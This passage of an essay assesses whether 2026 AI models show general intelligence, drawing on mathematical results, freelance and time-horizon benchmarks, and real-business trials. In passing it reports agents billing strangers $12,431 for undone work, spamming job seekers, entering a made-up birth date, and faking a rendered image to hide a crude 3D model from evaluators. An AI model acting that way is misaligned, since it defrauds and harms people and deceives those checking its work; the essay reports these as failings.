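A different objection still stands. Mathematics is only one domain, and an unusual one, because people can state its problems exactly and a computer can check the answers. In May, Newport compared OpenAI to a drunk looking for his keys under the streetlight, because its most impressive results came in the few areas that suit language models. He warned against generalising from mathematics and coding to other uses. Williams similarly imagines models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

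Checking helps during training because a program can mark millions of a model's attempts without human help. Leech and colleagues report the total number of problems tried, which Marcus had asked for in May. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems, and the 372 results are 9% of that. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Checking also lets mathematicians discard the failures, which makes this rate extraordinary for problems that had defeated everyone else. The same rate would cause trouble for a company that received advice on 4,000 decisions and couldn't tell which 6% of it was brilliant.

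However, the sorting of successful attempts from failed ones may not have depended entirely on automatic checks, since only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn only three of the 372 results and repaired only 14, but few people had read them closely. If the model recognised which of its attempts had succeeded, it has some of the reliability that the response demands, but if OpenAI's staff or other software did the sorting, the credit belongs partly to them. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, because OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

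The response also objects that models need people to formulate their tasks, evaluate their answers and correct them. Solving the problems now takes much less help than this suggests. OpenAI says that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the October results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. Lean can do much of the evaluation. But people still formulated the tasks, and a famous conjecture is about as well formulated as a task can be, because specialists have often spent decades working out exactly what to ask.

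The models were weakest at exposition, which Lean can't check. They produced correct proofs that experts could barely read, with irrelevant citations and no clear account of the main idea. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years. Even within mathematics, the models did better at proof than at explanation, which fits Marcus's expectation that AI will do best where a computer can verify the answer.

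Even when a program can check the answers to a problem, a breakthrough isn't guaranteed. Epoch AI's set of unsolved problems with answers that can be checked this way includes the search for elliptic curves of large rank. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. A simple geometric rule turns this solution into others that are fractions, such as x = 129/100, y = 383/1000. A curve's rank is, roughly, the number of starting solutions needed to generate all the rest. Between August and November, people using AI raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. They used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which is largely in line with the argument in the response. Nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit.

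## Paid work, long tasks and the economy

Most paid work is harder for a computer to check than a proof. For example, a computer can't tell whether a client will accept a logo. This makes paid work a better test of the response's fifth premise, that current systems lack flexible and reliable competence in the real world. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite four economic studies to support this premise, but none tested what models can do. Other researchers have tested this directly, and their results strongly supported the response in February 2026 but supported it much less by November.

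### What the economic studies measured

The longer version of the response cites two papers for its claim that the best systems "can reliably perform only a small fraction" of the tasks in a typical occupation. One is *GPTs are GPTs*, by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, released as a preprint in 2023 and published in *Science* in 2024. They gave human raters and GPT-4 descriptions of the tasks that make up American jobs and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. They called such tasks "exposed". In the 2023 version, about 15% of tasks were exposed to a language model alone, and around half were exposed if companies built further software on top of the model.

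Eloundou and her colleagues did not test how well models performed the tasks. A task can count as exposed even if a worker has to correct the model's mistakes, so exposure doesn't show that a model can do the task reliably. Nor does it set an upper limit on performance, since the raters had the models of 2023 in mind. Eloundou and her colleagues also suggest that language models may be a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine, which makes their paper an odd one to cite as evidence of how little the models can do.

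The other paper, by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, ranks occupations by how much they rely on abilities related to language modelling. Telemarketers and university teachers of literature are near the top. The ranking only compares occupations with one another, so it doesn't measure what fraction of any job a model can do.

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* is a forecast. It estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, over ten years. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each of them:

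Share of tasks: 0.199 × 0.23 = 0.046

Saving per task: 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144

Gain in productivity: 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

The 0.199 is the share of tasks exposed to AI, which Acemoglu takes from Eloundou's ratings. He assumes that companies will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these tasks within ten years. The 27% is a saving in labour costs, taken from early experiments with writers and customer-service workers. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks.

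Acemoglu got 0.66% because he assumed AI had modest abilities, though Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat the figure as a sign of what AI lacks. If AI profitably took over 30% of tasks and cut their cost by 40%, the same formula would give a productivity gain of 12%. Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI would transform science, because he thought this unlikely within ten years. That assumption was reasonable in 2024, but it looks much less safe after the mathematical results of 2026.

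The last study, *The GenAI Divide* (2025), is about companies. The response's reference list gives its author as "Nanda, M.", but NANDA is the MIT research project that produced it. The report became famous for the claim that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The researchers reviewed over 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected 153 survey responses from senior managers at industry conferences. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't come from a random sample of firms, and the researchers described their figures as only directionally accurate. They also set a demanding standard for success, since a tool had to get past the pilot stage and show a measurable effect.

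The report's explanation for the failures supports the response more than the 95% figure does. Managers complained that the tools didn't remember feedback, adapt to how the company worked or improve with use. An employee who needed the same instructions every day would also bring a poor return. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-5, which they scored at zero for storing new long-term memories.

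### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures ability more directly, by giving AI agents the kind of project that people do for money online. Agents are models that can operate a computer and work through a job in many steps. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work, for $41 on average. After adding some projects from elsewhere and discarding many unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including animation, architecture, audio production and data analysis.

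Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633. In one published example, the agent has to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments, which took a person about 30 hours. The researchers keep 230 of the projects secret to prevent contamination.

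Three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. In the original study, the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. High agreement was easy to reach because the agents failed nearly every project, and evaluators who rejected everything would always have agreed. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

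The best score has risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The early failures were often basic. Some agents handed in corrupted files, and others delivered videos much shorter than the client had asked for, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The failures in July were subtler. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 designed a much better engagement ring than earlier models, but a close look at the prongs holding the stone showed that the ring still wasn't professional work.

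Some of the improvement came from better working conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The model also mattered a great deal. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed scores of 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The newest model scored about twice as high as the best of these.

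When the response came out, the best score was about 4%. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could have made a much stronger case with this score than with the four economic studies, because agents were failing at ordinary commissions while models won gold medals in mathematics. They would still have needed some care in generalizing about real-world work, since models were very poor at most kinds of design but good at some kinds of office work. Brand and Burnham report that in the same month GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat professionals on 74% of the tasks in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations and consists mostly of research and writing.

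It is less clear what a score of 41.3% means for general intelligence. Fable 5.2 isn't reliable by any ordinary standard, since a freelancer whose clients rejected 59% of the work would soon have no clients. But hardly any freelancer could do acceptable work in all 23 categories, and an architect who could also arrange music, animate advertisements and analyse data would be impressive even with a 41% success rate. Mazeika and colleagues compare the agents with a whole market of specialists, whereas Chen and colleagues require only the breadth and depth of a person.

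The index also leaves out some of the hardest parts of a job. It excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and each brief contains all the information the agent needs. Brand and Burnham therefore think even very high scores wouldn't mean AI could replace whole professions. They expect people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. In the medical experiment with members of the public, models had much more trouble when they had to get the facts from a person, and a client who "just wants something fresh" presents a similar problem.

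### Tasks that take people hours

Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that language models "struggle with long-horizon reasoning". The best-known measure of this comes from METR, which gives models software tasks and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

This number was growing fast when the response appeared. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. She had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March she considered that forecast much too low.

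The 12-hour estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks and few of them were very long. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could really be as short as about 5 hours or as long as about 28. The growth rate is more certain, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

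Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks were hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A success rate of 50% is also too low for most employers, so METR calculates an 80% horizon as well. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that this horizon passed 3 hours in April, which most forecasters had not expected until the end of the year. In October, Todd thought it was on track to reach 6 hours by the end of 2026.

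Even an 80% success rate per task is too low for many long projects. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks, the model has an 80% chance of getting each one right, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the project. The chance of success is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. At 98% per task, it is about 82%. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes can do much better, so success on long projects depends heavily on error correction, one of the abilities that, according to the response, models may lack.

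In November 2026, METR published results for a harder set of tasks, including much longer ones and some that call for judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of the judgment tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

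So models are weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically, as Marcus predicted when GPT-6 Astra came out. But the response describes a different weakness. A philosopher can grade an argument fairly quickly, while some of the programming tasks that models complete would take a person all day.

The Center for AI Safety also found that agents did no worse on freelance projects that had taken professionals longer. In July, models still could not transcribe a piece of music, which a trained musician can do quickly. Yet they finished some programming and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. By the end of the year, the length of a task was often a poor guide to whether a model could do it, although in February it was fair to say that models struggled with long tasks.

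### Fifteen businesses that lost money

On 30 November 2026, the company Andon Labs gave three leading models a task with very little structure. Each had to come up with five business ideas, turn them into real online businesses and make a profit. All 15 businesses lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that each business started with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, email, web hosting and a way to take payments. The models could start other agents as assistants, but they weren't allowed to send unsolicited messages. They had to deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

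| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least, but a company that did nothing would have beaten all 15. Astra applied the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away people who wanted to pay.

Fable did better than its loss suggests. It offered builders reports on whether a design meets energy rules and offered families printed funeral programmes on the same day, and strangers paid for both. But it spent too much on advertising. About 1.7% of people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with roughly 4% for businesses run by people.

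The trial is weak evidence that AI can't run a company. Few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours, and a fair comparison would need people who tried the same thing with the same money. The losses leave out the cost of running the models, though, so the true result was worse. The trial is better evidence of poor judgment. Even an inexperienced seller wouldn't turn away a willing customer, and more time or capital wouldn't have prevented that mistake.

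An earlier trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), went worse. Seven models were given $300 each, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. One had sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, another had sent job seekers so much spam that somebody complained publicly, and a third had put itself to sleep for over 40 hours in a row.

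Models do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending-machine business for a simulated year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. Its successor couldn't sell anything in the real world. The two tasks differ in many ways. For example, the simulation provides the business idea and covers a year, while the real businesses had three days. Still, Quattrociocchi and colleagues would expect this contrast when a benchmark removes the setting in which people use a skill.

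### Goals and supervision

These trials also bear on the response's claims that models lack persistent goals and rely on people to formulate their tasks, evaluate the results and correct them.

"Persistent goals" could mean goals that a model chooses for itself, which the essay doesn't require, or just sticking to a goal that somebody else has set. A café in Stockholm shows how the second can go wrong. Andon Labs put a Gemini model in charge of it in April 2026, with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the model arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. A member of Andon Labs' staff suspected that the model lost track of older orders when they dropped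 out of the text it could take in at once.

The model still had the goal of running a café but had lost track of what it had done to pursue it. A similar problem appeared in ARC-AGI-3, where better memory software largely solved it. The simulated year of vending also suggests that newer models can pursue a goal for a long time. The response's claim therefore fits the April café better than it fits the November models, at least for goals that people assign.

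Models also rely less on people to formulate their tasks than the response suggests, since nobody told Fable to sell funeral programmes. They still asked people for help with practical matters. Faisal reports that Astra requested human assistance 21 times and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Neon was more independent, but it twice typed a made-up date of birth into a form when asking a person first would have been better.

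The response is strongest on evaluation. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its acceptance rate for older models matched that of the human evaluators. The judge then accepted 17.9% of the projects by GPT-5.5, a newer model, while people accepted only 6.25%. A judge can find some faults only by opening the files in the right program and looking around, which AI judges still do badly. In one project, GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured 3D model of a bathroom, then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it.

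The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, and criticism from a second agent improved the work, so AI evaluation has some value. But anyone who uses such a system has to check its output.

### Why the economy has changed so little

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that machines with general intelligence would have had a larger economic effect by now. Todd agrees that AI hadn't had large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. People used it for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. That is more than experienced forecasters had expected for December, but less than 0.1% of the world economy.

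Chen and colleagues distinguish intelligence from profit, and the two can differ, since a brilliant refugee without a work permit earns nothing. But the response uses the economy only as evidence of intelligence, which requires only that able workers usually find employers.

Even useful technology often takes a long time to change an economy. The economic historian Paul David showed that factories had electric motors from the 1880s but gained little in productivity until the 1920s, when owners had rebuilt them around electric power. Companies that want to use AI also have to reorganise, give it access to their records and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. The effects may appear first where people know the technology best. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from November which found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

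Supporters of the response can reasonably reply that factories have to adapt to motors only because motors can't adapt themselves. A generally intelligent worker should be able to join a company as it is, learn how people work there and become useful within weeks. If companies have to rebuild themselves around AI, then AI is more like a motor than a new colleague. Managers in the NANDA survey similarly complained about tools that didn't learn.

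This is a fair criticism of the tools of 2025, but low reliability can also keep a growing ability from showing up in economic statistics. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each freelance project. If it had spent the full amount each time and succeeded 15.8% of the time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, more than the $633 that professionals charged on average. At a success rate of 41.3%, the cost falls to about $363. A client would also have to pay somebody to check which work was acceptable. But an agent can go from too expensive to good value within a few months, and in December 2026 the 41.3% result was only a few weeks old.

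### Marcus's public tests

Marcus has said in public which achievements would prove him wrong. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on five tasks, which Marcus would lose if AI could do at least three of them by 2029. He later agreed on ten tasks with Miles Brundage, four of them from the earlier list. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. Neither deadline has passed, so the last column of this table describes the evidence and not a verdict:

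| Task | Which list | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Both | Undecided |
| Do the same for a new novel | Both | Undecided |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Both | Models write long programs, but "bug-free" is a strict standard |
| Turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check | Both | Close, after the Lean proofs of October and November |
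| Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen | 2022 | Not close |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Brundage | Close, judging by ARC-AGI-3, though its games are simple |
| Write short biographies without inventing facts | Brundage | Undecided |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Brundage | Undecided |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery with little human help | Brundage | Arguably done in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize |
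| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book | Brundage | Only short passages have impressed expert readers |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | Brundage | Undecided |

Several of the undecided tasks depend on reliability. A model can write one accurate biography, so the judges would have to check many and decide how many invented facts to allow. The two sides in *Nature* also left open how many errors to allow.

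Of the tasks in Marcus's 2022 bet, cooking is the furthest from what language models are trained to do. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 succeeded in 64.9% of a set of simulated robot tasks, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. This is rapid progress, but still far short of cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus can lose the bet even if AI cannot cook. If AI can convert proofs and write the long programs, it needs to complete only one more task, either the one on novels or the one on films.

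Marcus's record as a forecaster is mixed. He expected AI to do best where computers can check the answers, and that has held up well. But Todd recounts that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and that Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Many AI researchers also expected slower progress. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a problem of that kind until about 2054.

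The bet with Brundage is safer for Marcus than the one he offered Musk, partly because its deadline is earlier. Brundage also loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks, and it could easily fail both the Pulitzer-calibre book and the Oscar-calibre screenplay.
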